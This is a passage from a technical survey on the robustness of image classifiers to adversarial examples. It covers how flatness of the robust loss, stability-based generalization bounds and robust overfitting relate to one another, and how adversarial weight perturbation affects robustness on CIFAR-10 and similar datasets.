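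The two kinds of flatness may also conflict. Making the loss flatter in the input can reduce $c$, which can raise the constant $C_{wx}^2/c$ and with it the limit on how fast the gradient of the robust loss changes with the weights. Kanai and colleagues offer this as a reason adversarial training is hard, and they return to the relationship in a 2023 journal article. But the constant rises only if $c$ falls by a larger factor than $C_{wx}^2$. Multiplying the whole loss by 0.1, for example, makes both $c$ and $C_{wx}$ ten times smaller, so the constant also falls tenfold.

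### From a moving attack to a sharper loss

An attack that adapts as the weights change can only add upward curvature to the loss. At the current weights, the robust loss equals the loss on the current worst input. At any other weights, it is at least as high as the loss on that same input, so it rises at least as much when the weights move. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) uses a related property called weak convexity. If the clean loss is smooth, adding a large enough multiple of $\|w\|^2$ to the robust loss makes it convex. Any kinks in the robust loss must therefore point downward, like the bottom of a V.

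*Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) studies a model whose curvature can be calculated exactly. Let $w=(2,0)$, $x=(2,0)$ and $y=1$, and let the attack move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. The clean loss has curvature 0.071 along the first weight and zero along the second. The attack moves the input to $(1.5,0)$, where the model is less confident, and the curvature along the first weight rises to 0.102. The curvature along the second weight rises to 0.012 because the direction of the attack changes with the direction of $w$, and it would stay at zero if the attacked input were held fixed.

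Liu and colleagues estimated the top 20 Hessian eigenvalues of ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with different perturbation radii. A larger radius consistently gave larger eigenvalues, even after they divided the eigenvalues by the typical size of the robust loss at random weights. They also moved a trained network's weights a short way forward and backward along a line and compared the resulting attacks. Along a random direction, the robust error stayed the same and the two attacks were nearly identical, but along the sharpest direction, the error rose steeply and the attacks differed much more. This fits the theory, although a weight change that strongly alters the network would probably alter both the error and the attack anyway.

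A Hessian can miss the effect of kinks. The average of $|w-a_i|$ over many points $a_i$ spread evenly between $-1$ and 1 is close to $(1+w^2)/2$, which has second derivative 1, but the second derivative of the average itself is zero except at the kinks. A training set with thousands of examples, each with kinks at different weights, could behave the same way. The rise in robust loss over a finite weight change, measured with a fresh attack at the new weights, includes the effect of the kinks.

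### Non-smoothness and the generalization gap

Algorithmic stability connects the jumps to performance on new data. Take two training sets of $n$ examples that differ in one example, and run SGD on both with the same random choices. If the final weights are always close, the trained model depends little on any one example, and its expected generalization gap is small.

For a smooth, convex loss and a small enough learning rate, an SGD step on a shared example never moves the two weight vectors farther apart. Only the differing example can do that, and SGD draws it with probability $1/n$. On the robust loss, the two gradients can differ by up to $2\epsilon C_{wx}$ even on a shared example and at almost equal weights, so every step can add to the distance. Let $G$ be the largest possible norm of the weight gradient and $\alpha_t$ the learning rate at step $t$. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022),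 in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, derive

$$\text{expected robust generalization gap}\le G\left(2\epsilon C_{wx}+\frac{2G}{n}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

The first term grows with the attack radius and training time but does not shrink with more data. For 50,000 training images and $\epsilon=8/255$, it exceeds the second term unless $C_{wx}$ is at least 1,570 times smaller than $G$.

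Xing and colleagues had earlier treated the robust loss as an arbitrary non-smooth convex function. For a constant learning rate $\alpha$, their bound on the distance between the weights is of order $\alpha\sqrt T+\alpha T/n$. They also constructed a case with a smooth clean loss in which adversarial training produces a distance about as large as this bound. Keeping both the bound and the training error small would take about $n^2$ steps with a learning rate of $n^{-3/2}$. For CIFAR-10, that means 2.5 billion steps at a learning rate of about $9\times10^{-8}$. Xiao and colleagues object that this bound does not contain $\epsilon$, so it is the same for a negligible attack as for a strong one. Their own upper bound grows as $\epsilon T$, but their lower bound, for a constructed function, grows only as $\epsilon\sqrt T$.

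### How much of robust overfitting this explains

Training longer reduces the error on the training set but raises the stability bound. Xiao and colleagues add the two and find a best stopping time, after which the term that depends on the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ dominates. They identify this point with the start of robust overfitting. When the radius term is the larger part of the bound, the best stopping time is proportional to $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, so making the radius four times as large halves the stopping time.

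Their experiments show an effect in the same direction. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with a fixed learning rate and five perturbation radii, and robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii. The decline was closer to linear in training time $T$ for small radii and closer to $\sqrt T$ for large ones. They do not explain this difference.

The timing fits less well under the usual schedule. In another of their experiments, the learning rate was 0.1 for 100 passes through the data, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. About 95% of the sum $\sum_t\alpha_t$ had accumulated by pass 100, so the bound almost stopped growing just as robust test accuracy began to fall.

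Another problem is that the radius term does not depend on $n$, although Liu and colleagues cite evidence that more training data narrows the robust generalization gap. The main derivation also assumes convexity. The non-convex version keeps the radius term and uses constants that must hold for all weights. Neither version includes the sharpness of the minimum that training reaches, so these bounds do not show that a flatter robust loss generalizes better.

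### Later theory

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, obtain bounds that shrink as $1/n$, provided that the attack used for evaluation changes at a limited rate as the weights change. Their bound for standard PGD converges to a constant because the sign function breaks this condition. Even the bounds that shrink are far too large to use as guarantees, because the non-convex one contains a sum of powers of a number that is at least 2, and this sum exceeds $10^{30}$ after 100 steps.

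Tian and Mao warn that an upper bound may not explain poor generalization, and their experiments are more informative. They replaced the sign function in PGD with $\tanh(\gamma z)$, which is smooth but approaches the sign function as $\gamma$ grows. When they tested each network with its own training attack, training with $\gamma=100{,}000$ produced robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, and training with $\gamma=10$ did not. But networks trained with the smoother attacks remained vulnerable to standard PGD even on their training images. A smooth function also takes shorter steps where input gradients are small, so the experiment weakened the attack as well as smoothing it.

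It is also unclear whether a more exact attack reduces the generalization gap. The bounds of Xing and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues get worse when training uses an inaccurate attack. But *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024) derives bounds suggesting that the gap can be smaller when training updates the perturbations and weights simultaneously, without fully optimizing the attack at each step.

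Other recent work extends the original analysis to new settings. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) applies the approach of Liu and colleagues to attacks that change only a few pixels. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) extends the stability bound to training distributed among several agents, and the bound again contains terms from the radius and the accumulated learning rates. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness to random perturbations, uses the same approximate form of smoothness.

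Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, criticize such bounds as loose and static, and reintroduce curvature. They treat the weights at each stage of training as random, with covariance $\Sigma$ produced by the noise of SGD. Their bound on the robust loss on new data contains the term $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the robust training loss. If the weights have the same variance in every direction, this term is the average-case sharpness of the robust loss.

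In Xu and Zhang's account, cutting the learning rate shrinks the cloud of weights along sharp directions, and robust accuracy jumps on both training and test data. The Hessian eigenvalues then keep rising until their growth outweighs the shrinkage of the cloud, and test robustness declines. This account fits the timing better than one based on accumulated learning rates. However, $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$ describes how the training loss varies across the cloud, so it relates to test robustness only through the upper bound. Xu and Zhang also measure the rise in curvature but do not derive it, and their Hessian estimates ignore how the attack changes with the weights.

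## Flatness and robust overfitting measured across trained networks

Several groups have measured whether networks with a sharper robust loss have a larger robust generalization gap, which the bounds in the last section do not settle. Early studies followed single training runs, and later ones compared many finished networks.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving or levels off. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that robust accuracy can instead get worse during adversarial training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks and lowered the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust error on test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, although robust loss on the training images kept falling.

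They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets:

| Dataset | Attack radius ($\ell_\infty$) | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Robust error also rose under attacks bounded in Euclidean distance, by 1.2 to 5.7 percentage points on the three smaller datasets and by 31.8 points on ImageNet. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor changes in network size prevented the rise.

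The simplest remedy is early stopping, which saves the network as it was at its most robust point in training. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, a method that also penalizes differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. The robust error first reported for TRADES was 43.4%. When Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment, the error was 44.1% at its lowest and 50.6% at the end of training, so much of the apparent advantage of TRADES came from the choice of when to stop training. They chose the stopping point using the test images, so the lowest errors are slightly optimistic. Of the other remedies they tried, including weight penalties and data augmentation, only adding unlabeled images improved on early stopping, and only at certain points in training.

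### Attacking the perturbed network

To see whether robust overfitting coincides with a sharper loss, we can move the weights $w$ a distance $\alpha$ along some direction $d$ and plot the robust loss

$$g(\alpha)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(w+\alpha d,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

The two early attempts that found no link between flatness and robust generalization reused the adversarial examples generated for the original weights $w$ at every $\alpha$. This made the measured loss away from $w$ too low.

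The one-weight model from the last section illustrates the size of the error. Its clean loss is $\log(1+e^{wx})$ at $x=1$, and the attacker can move $x$ by up to 1.2. At $w=0.1$, the worst input is 2.2 and the loss is 0.81. If the weight changes to $-0.1$, the loss at that input is 0.59, but the worst input is now $-0.2$, where the loss is 0.70. Reusing the old attack therefore doubles the apparent drop in robust loss, from 0.11 to 0.22.

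*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* plots $g$, running a new 10-step PGD attack at each $\alpha$. Each direction $d$ is random, with its filters scaled to the norms of the corresponding filters in the network. Ten such directions gave similar curves.

A residual network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with learning-rate reductions after epochs 100 and 150, reached its highest test robustness at epoch 103. Up to that point, the robust loss was flat around the weights, and the network was almost as robust on test images as on training images. Afterwards, the loss around the weights became steeper, and the gap between training and test robustness widened to 41 percentage points by epoch 200. The same pattern appeared with two other architectures, two other datasets, a Euclidean attack and two other learning-rate schedules.

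Networks trained with TRADES and three other improvements on plain adversarial training, including early stopping, also had flatter curves and smaller gaps. But Stutz and colleagues drew similar plots and found that judging curves by eye has limits. Smaller batches and the Adam optimizer made networks more robust without making the curves look flatter. A network trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the weights in a harmful direction at each training step, looked flat along random directions but very sharp along adversarial ones.

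### Average-case and worst-case sharpness of the robust loss

Stutz and colleagues replaced the plots with two numbers. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they compute

$$S_{\text{avg}}^{\text{rob}}=\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(w+\nu,x+\delta,y)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(w,x+\delta,y),$$

$$S_{\text{max}}^{\text{rob}}=\max_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(w+\nu,x+\delta,y)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(w,x+\delta,y),$$

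and average over 1,000 test images. The weight perturbation $\nu$ may change each layer by up to a fraction $\xi$ of that layer's norm. For the average case, $\xi$ is 0.5, and the procedure draws ten random perturbations for every batch of 128 images and attacks the images again after each one. For the worst case, gradient ascent adjusts the weights and images together for 20 steps, starting from ten random points. Each batch gets its own weight perturbation, so this is a form of the m-sharpness described earlier, with $m=128$.

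The worst-case radius $\xi$ is 0.00075 in the main text and 0.003 in the supplement, and the results are nearly identical. Both values are more than 160 times smaller than the average-case radius, yet the adversarial perturbation raises the robust loss more than random perturbations do. In the baseline network, which used plain adversarial training without early stopping, the increase was 6.48 for the adversarial perturbation and 1.21 for the random ones.

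Once robust overfitting began in the baseline's training, both measures rose along with robust loss on test images. Early stopping therefore selected a network that was both flatter and more robust.

### Comparing more than 70 networks

Stutz and colleagues then trained more than 70 networks on CIFAR-10, nearly all with the same ResNet-18 architecture but with different training methods and settings. Across these networks, robust loss and average-case sharpness had the Pearson correlation of 0.85 mentioned earlier and a rank correlation of 0.87. The Pearson correlation between robust loss and worst-case sharpness was only 0.54.

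The table gives ten of their networks, ordered by robust error under AutoAttack. None of them used early stopping.

| Training method | Robust error, test | Robust error, training | Robust loss, test | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional unlabeled images | 48.9% | 43.2% | 1.2 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment (strong image distortions) | 54.0% | 47.9% | 1.3 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
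| AWP | 54.3% | 43.1% | 1.3 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Label noise (random labels for some images) | 56.2% | 30.0% | 1.6 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Weight clipping (a cap on each weight's size) | 56.5% | 39.0% | 1.5 | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| TRADES | 56.7% | 15.8% | 1.7 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| EntropySGD | 58.6% | 46.1% | 1.6 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| MiSH (a smooth replacement for ReLU) | 59.8% | 5.3% | 3.7 | 1.56 | 3.54 |
| Label smoothing (less confident target labels) | 61.2% | 8.0% | 2.1 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
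| Plain adversarial training | 62.8% | 10.7% | 3.9 | 1.21 | 6.48 |

The most robust networks are fairly flat and the baseline is sharp, but for the networks in between, flatness and robustness are only loosely related. Label noise and TRADES gave almost the same robust error, though the TRADES network was 1.7 times as sharp in the average case and 2.4 times as sharp in the worst case. AutoAugment gave a lower robust error than label noise, with higher average-case sharpness but lower worst-case sharpness. EntropySGD, which seeks flat minima, had the lowest average-case sharpness in the table but only a middling robust error.

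Some networks outside the table contradict the trend more clearly. Training on batches of 8 images instead of 128 reduced robust error from 62.8% to 58.2%, but raised average-case sharpness from about 1.2 to 1.55 and worst-case sharpness from about 6.5 to 12.3. AWP with very small weight perturbations gave a similar result, with a robust error of 58.7% and sharpness values of 1.44 and 13.8. Stronger weight clipping improved robustness and lowered worst-case sharpness, but raised average-case sharpness. Stutz and colleagues conclude that a method needs at least average-case or worst-case flatness to do well.

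Worst-case sharpness also varies between repeated runs. It was 6.49 in the first run of the baseline and 5.1 in a second. Training noise may therefore explain part of the weaker correlation, and small differences between methods in the last column mean little.

### Flatness and how closely a network fits its training images

A network can have a small robust generalization gap either because it is robust on test images or because it is not very robust on training images. Among the 19 networks tabulated in Stutz and colleagues' main comparison, robust error ranged from 48.9% to 62.8% on test images and from 3.2% to 47.9% on training images, so most of the variation in the gap came from differences in robust error on training images.

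Sharpness showed the same split. In the published figures for these 19 networks, average-case sharpness correlates at 0.86 with the gap in robust error, which agrees with claim (b), that flatness of the robust loss shrinks this gap. But it correlates at $-0.86$ with robust error on training images and at only 0.66 with robust error on test images. The flatter networks had smaller gaps mainly because they fitted the attacked training images less closely.

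Stutz and colleagues suggest that strong regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, helps by finding flatter minima. The same correlations would appear if regularization reduced robust overfitting in some other way and flattened the loss as a side effect. AutoAugment, for example, distorts the images so heavily that training usually does not converge. The network trained with it had a robust error of 47.9% even on training images, so curvature is not needed to explain its small gap between training and test error.

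Early stopping removes most of the differences in robustness. It lowered the baseline's robust error from 62.8% to 54.6% and MiSH's from 59.8% to 53.7%. Stutz and colleagues had sorted the 19 networks into three groups by robust error at the end of training. With early stopping, the good, middle and poor groups averaged 53.6%, 56.0% and 54.4%, so the poor group had lower error than the middle one. Sharpness at the end of training is thus a better indicator of how far a network has overfitted than of how robust its training method can make it.

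### Confidence affects both measurements

Robust loss and its sharpness both depend on how confident a network is in its wrong predictions on attacked inputs. Suppose an attack makes the logit of a wrong class exceed that of the correct class by 8, and a weight perturbation increases this difference to 10. With two classes, the robust loss is about 8 and the perturbation raises it by about 2. Halving all logits reduces the loss to about 4 and the rise to about 1, though the same attacks still succeed. Networks that differed only in the scale of their logits could therefore show a strong correlation between robust loss and sharpness even though they all had the same robust error.

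Stutz and colleagues also trained a network with the learning rate fixed at 0.05. Its robust error was 62.9%, almost the same as the baseline's 62.8%. It had a lower robust loss than the baseline (1.9 against 3.9) and was flatter, with an average-case sharpness of 0.44 against 1.22 and a worst-case sharpness of 0.9 against 6.49. This comparison supports a link between flatness and robust loss, but not between flatness and robust error.

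Stutz and colleagues chose robust loss as their main measure because robust error changes little while robust loss is above about 2.3, as it is for many of their overfitted networks. Loss and error can also respond differently to label smoothing and label noise. Both methods give the network nearly the same target probabilities on average, but smoothing uses these probabilities directly as targets, while noise replaces some labels at random. Smoothing cut the baseline's robust loss from 3.9 to 2.1 but its robust error by only 1.6 percentage points. Label noise cut the loss to 1.6 and the error by 6.6 points.

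Stutz and colleagues also measured eight pretrained networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, all trained with early stopping. These networks were, as a group, more robust and flatter than the ones Stutz and colleagues had trained, which fits the overall trend. Within the group, however, the trend reverses. The published figures give a correlation of $-0.84$ between robust loss and average-case sharpness, so the flatter networks tended to have higher robust loss. Eight networks with different architectures are weak evidence for a general rule.

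The flattest of the eight networks, with an average-case sharpness of 0.08, illustrates the role of confidence. It misclassified only 15% of clean images, but it gave even correct answers low probabilities, so its clean loss was 1.84, close to the 2.3 of a network that gives every class equal probability. Its robust error of 45.8% was in the middle of the group.

### Hessian eigenvalues and the sharpness of the clean loss

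Measurements of how adversarial training affects curvature have given conflicting results. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) suggests robust training as a way to avoid sharp minima. In one of its experiments, five further passes of adversarial training moved an already trained network to a point with smaller curvature. Liu and colleagues later found, however, that larger attack radii gave larger Hessian eigenvalues.

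Stutz and colleagues argue that such eigenvalues are not comparable between networks, because rescaling the weights changes the eigenvalues without affecting robustness. In the same check, average-case sharpness varied only between 1.21 and 1.36, a spread they attribute to random sampling.

The top eigenvalue did not track robustness across training methods either. For the clean loss, it was 5773 with EntropySGD and 1990 for the baseline, even though the EntropySGD network had the lower robust error. But within the baseline's training run, where the weight scale changes less than between methods, the top eigenvalue did rise during robust overfitting.

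The sharpness of the clean loss predicts robustness poorly, even with layer-relative perturbations. Its average-case sharpness correlated only weakly with robust loss on test images. Its worst-case sharpness rose when the baseline overfitted but showed no clear relationship with robustness across networks. Worst-case sharpness was 15.0 for the network trained with AutoAugment and 3.5 for the one trained with a constant learning rate, yet the AutoAugment network's robust error was nearly nine percentage points lower.

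### A larger comparison

In a comparison of 1,344 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, found that most measures of flatness were poor predictors of the robust generalization gap. They varied eight choices:

- three architectures
- ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training
- one or ten attack steps during training
- training with or without AWP
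- four batch sizes
- data augmentation
- additional training images
- early stopping

They measured association with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of network pairs that two quantities put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average-case measure of Stutz and colleagues had a correlation of $-0.36$ with the gap. In about 68% of pairs, the network with the sharper robust loss had the smaller gap, the opposite of what claim (b) predicts.

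Part of this reversal may come from the choice of networks. The number of combinations implies that 192 of the networks had ordinary training. Such networks usually have almost no robustness on either training or test images, so the gap between the two is small however sharp their robust loss is. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with the same training method, the average correlation weakened to $-0.24$.

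Kim and colleagues also computed sharpness on training images, whereas the main results of Stutz and colleagues use test images. A network that has fitted its training images very confidently can have a nearly flat robust loss on those images and a high, sharp one on new images. But Stutz and colleagues found a positive relationship, though a weaker one, when they measured sharpness on training images, so the choice of images cannot fully explain why their results differ.

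The two strongest predictors of the gap both measured how confidently a network fitted its attacked training images. They were the margin in predicted probabilities (correlation 0.79) and the robust training loss (correlation $-0.78$). Networks that fitted these images more closely had larger gaps. To separate this effect from flatness, Kim and colleagues grouped networks whose robust training loss differed by at most 0.1. Within these groups, the correlation between average-case sharpness and the gap averaged $-0.12$, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Flatness therefore added little to the robust training loss as a predictor of the gap.

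One flatness measure, based on how far the weights can move before accuracy falls substantially, initially looked much better. Its correlation with the gap was 0.59 when Kim and colleagues computed it on attacked images. They attribute this to the measure distinguishing robust from non-robust networks, but among networks with similar robust training loss, the correlation was $-0.19$.

Networks with larger input gradients on clean training images tended to have smaller gaps, which is also not what one might expect. The correlation was $-0.42$ overall and $-0.35$ within groups of networks with similar robust training loss. Within those groups, the input gradient predicted the gap better than any of the flatness measures.

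Kim and colleagues found that the average-case measure was more closely related to robust accuracy than to the gap. They attacked the networks with 10-step PGD instead of AutoAttack, so some robust accuracies are probably too high. Their results also do not rule out that flattening the loss during training improves robustness, even if the flatness of finished networks is a poor way to rank them.

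### Combining curvature with the size of the weights

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, an earlier version of their work on learning dynamics, combine curvature with the norm of each layer's weights. Their derivation starts from a PAC-Bayes bound for randomly perturbed networks. Suppose that layer $k$ has weights $W_k$ and receives Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_k^2$. One part of the bound is

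$$\sum_k\left(\frac{\|W_k\|^2}{2\lambda\sigma_k^2}+\sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_k)\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the robust training loss for that layer. The first term is the cost of specifying the weights, which falls as the noise grows. The second limits the rise in robust loss that the noise causes. Choosing the variance that minimizes the sum for each layer gives $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$ times

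$$\mathrm{WCI}=\sum_k\sqrt{\|W_k\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_k)}.$$

Each term of the weight-curvature index is the square root of the norm-times-trace proxy for one layer. Like relative sharpness, the index stays the same when we rescale one ReLU layer and undo the change in the next.

The full bound has another term that compares the network's robust loss on new data with that of its noisy copies. Xu and Zhang leave this term out, arguing from earlier work that it falls when the curvature term falls. The index is therefore suggested by the theory but does not bound the gap by itself.

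Xu and Zhang tracked the index while training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. On all three datasets it followed the gaps in robust loss and robust error, particularly during robust overfitting. Weight norms mattered most early in training, and the Hessian traces became more important after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. Xu and Zhang list as limitations that the index fluctuated heavily and took a lot of computation.

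To test a practical use, they adjusted the learning rate whenever the index exceeded a threshold after pass 100. Final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.98%, compared with 46.35% under the standard schedule. The best accuracy reached during training differed less, at 53.80% compared with 53.04%, so most of the gain came from avoiding the later decline. Results were similar for thresholds from 10 to 100, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on the value of the index rather than on changing the learning rate late in training.

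### A common influence on confidence and curvature

Ordinary training provides more direct evidence that confidence affects sharpness. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and tracked sharpness and calibration error, the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy. They measured sharpness by approximating the top Hessian eigenvalue of the clean loss. On training images, sharpness and calibration error had a correlation of 0.84 for SGD and 0.92 for SAM over the course of training.

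Their explanation rests on the logit margin $m$, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. With $K$ classes, the probability of the correct class satisfies

$$1-p_y\le(K-1)e^{-m}.$$

A large positive margin therefore leaves little probability for the wrong classes. This limits the calibration error, because the network is confident and correct, and it also limits the curvature of the cross-entropy. Morosini and colleagues state their theorem using the smallest margin that an attacker can produce within radius $\epsilon$. If $Q$ is the average of $e^{-m}$ with these robust margins, and the logits change by at most $C$ per unit of weight change, then

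$$\text{calibration error}\le(K-1)\,Q,\qquad\lambda_{\max}\le2C^2(K-1)\,Q.$$

Large robust margins therefore guarantee a flat clean loss if $C$ is not too large. The converse does not hold, because a network that is confidently wrong has a very negative margin and a huge $Q$, but the curvature of its loss with respect to the logits is close to zero. The result also does not require robust margins, since the same inequalities hold with ordinary margins, which are never smaller.

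On test images, the correlation between sharpness and calibration error remained above 0.95 for SGD and SAM but fell to 0.15 for AdamW and $-0.10$ for Muon, two other optimizers. Muon produced very large margins on training images, which made calibration error there almost zero, but the network was overconfident on test images that it misclassified. These experiments did not use adversarial training or measure robust error. They show that a network's margins can affect both its confidence and its sharpness. The comparisons between adversarially trained networks do not rule out a common influence of this kind.

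## Adversarial weight perturbation and related training methods

Flattening the robust loss during training and checking whether robustness on test images improves is a more direct test of claim (b) than comparing finished networks. The best-known method of this kind is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang proposed in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*.

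### One step of AWP

Ordinary adversarial training minimizes the robust loss at the current weights $w$. AWP minimizes it at the worst weights nearby:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\nu^{(l)}\|\le\gamma\|w^{(l)}\|}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(w+\nu,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

The constant $\gamma$ limits the change in each layer $l$ to a small fraction of that layer's norm, typically 0.005 or 0.01. The training objective equals the robust loss at $w$ plus its worst-case sharpness within this radius.

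With the default settings, training on one batch of images takes four steps:

1. Run ten steps of PGD against the network with weights $w$ to get attacked images.
2. Compute the gradient $g^{(l)}$ of the average loss on these images with respect to each layer's weights, and set $\nu^{(l)}=\gamma\|w^{(l)}\|\,g^{(l)}/\|g^{(l)}\|$. This moves every layer the full allowed distance uphill.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the same attacked images at the perturbed weights $w+\nu$.
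4. Return to $w$ and take an ordinary descent step using the gradient from step 3.

Suppose a single weight $w$ has robust loss $\tfrac h2(w-2)^2$ and is just above the minimum at 2. With $\gamma=0.005$, AWP's uphill step moves the weight to about 2.01, where the slope is $0.01h$. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature $h$ is 10, the update moves the weight by 0.01, well past the minimum. If $h$ is 0.1, the update moves it only 0.0001. AWP therefore keeps disturbing the weights in a sharp minimum but has little effect in a flat one.

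Away from a minimum, the size of the gradient matters more than the curvature. To first order, the loss at the perturbed weights is

$$\rho(w+\nu)\approx\rho(w)+\gamma\sum_l\|w^{(l)}\|\,\|g^{(l)}\|,$$

where $\rho$ is the robust loss on the batch. AWP thus penalizes large gradients, which Liu and colleagues found often persist late in adversarial training.

AWP adds little to training time, about 8% in Wu, Xia and Wang's measurements. Ten PGD steps and one weight update take 11 forward and backward passes, and AWP adds one more.

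The default procedure does not attack the images again after perturbing the weights. This shortcut makes sharpness measurements too low, but it seems to matter little for training. Repeating steps 1 and 2 with a new attack on the perturbed network improved robustness only slightly, and taking five or ten uphill steps instead of one made almost no difference.

### Gains in robustness

Wu, Xia and Wang trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on each of three datasets for 200 epochs. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with radius 8/255. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on test images.

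| Dataset | Training | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 52.79% | 44.44% | 85.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | With AWP | 55.39% | 54.73% | 82.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 27.22% | 20.82% | 56.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | With AWP | 30.71% | 30.28% | 54.19% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 53.36% | 44.49% | 92.18% |
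| SVHN | With AWP | 59.12% | 55.87% | 93.85% |

On CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy at the end of training by 10.3 percentage points, but early stopping without AWP would have recovered 8.4 of those points. When the best checkpoints are compared, robust accuracy was 2.6 points higher with AWP and clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower. This robust accuracy gain is harder to dismiss because it is an improvement over early stopping. Under attacks bounded in Euclidean distance, AWP improved both robust and clean accuracy on all three datasets.

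AWP did not eliminate robust overfitting. On SVHN, robust accuracy still fell by more than three points after its peak, and Stutz and colleagues note that early stopping is still necessary.

AWP also improved robustness under AutoAttack. It raised the robust accuracy of wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 from 52.60% to 54.04% with plain adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. The improvement was much smaller for robust self-training (RST), which adds 500,000 unlabeled images to the training set and labels them with an ordinary classifier. AWP raised RST's robust accuracy from 59.53% to 60.05% and lowered its clean accuracy from 89.69% to 88.25%.

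Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) repeated these comparisons in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*. Under AutoAttack, AWP added 1.5 points with plain adversarial training, 2.7 with TRADES and only 0.1 with RST. AWP and additional data both reduce overfitting, so AWP helps less once a network has enough data.

### The flattest network is not the most robust

Wu, Xia and Wang found that a larger $\gamma$ made the robust loss flatter along random directions and the robust generalization gap smaller. At $\gamma=0.02$, the largest value they plotted, the loss was flattest and the gap smallest, but robust accuracy had fallen on both training and test images. This agrees with claim (b), which concerns only the gap, but it also shows that a network can become less robust as its loss gets flatter and its gap shrinks.

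They also replaced the worst-case weight perturbation with a random one. Random noise did not improve test robustness at any size they tried. Up to $\gamma=0.3$, it hardly changed the flatness of the loss or the robustness. At $\gamma=0.6$ and above, it flattened the loss but made training so difficult that robustness declined.

Random noise has to be so large because the network has about 11 million weights. A random vector in that many dimensions has only about 1/3,300 of its length along any particular direction, such as that of the gradient. AWP instead puts the whole perturbation in the direction where the loss rises fastest.

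Random noise with $\gamma=1$ made the loss look about as flat as AWP did with $\gamma=0.005$, but only AWP improved robustness. Flatness along random directions therefore cannot fully explain AWP's success. The two networks may have differed in worst-case sharpness, which these plots do not measure.

Unlike AWP, weight penalties and data augmentation did not improve on early stopping, as Rice and colleagues had already found. This suggests that not every regularizer provides AWP's benefit, but these experiments do not separate the effect of flatness from other effects of the weight perturbation.

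### The PAC-Bayes argument

Wu, Xia and Wang justify AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, but the bound does not explain why AWP works. It applies to the robust error of a network whose weights receive Gaussian noise $u$. With probability at least $1-q$ over the choice of $n$ training examples, the average robust error on new data is at most
$$\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)]+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(2n/q)}{n}},$$
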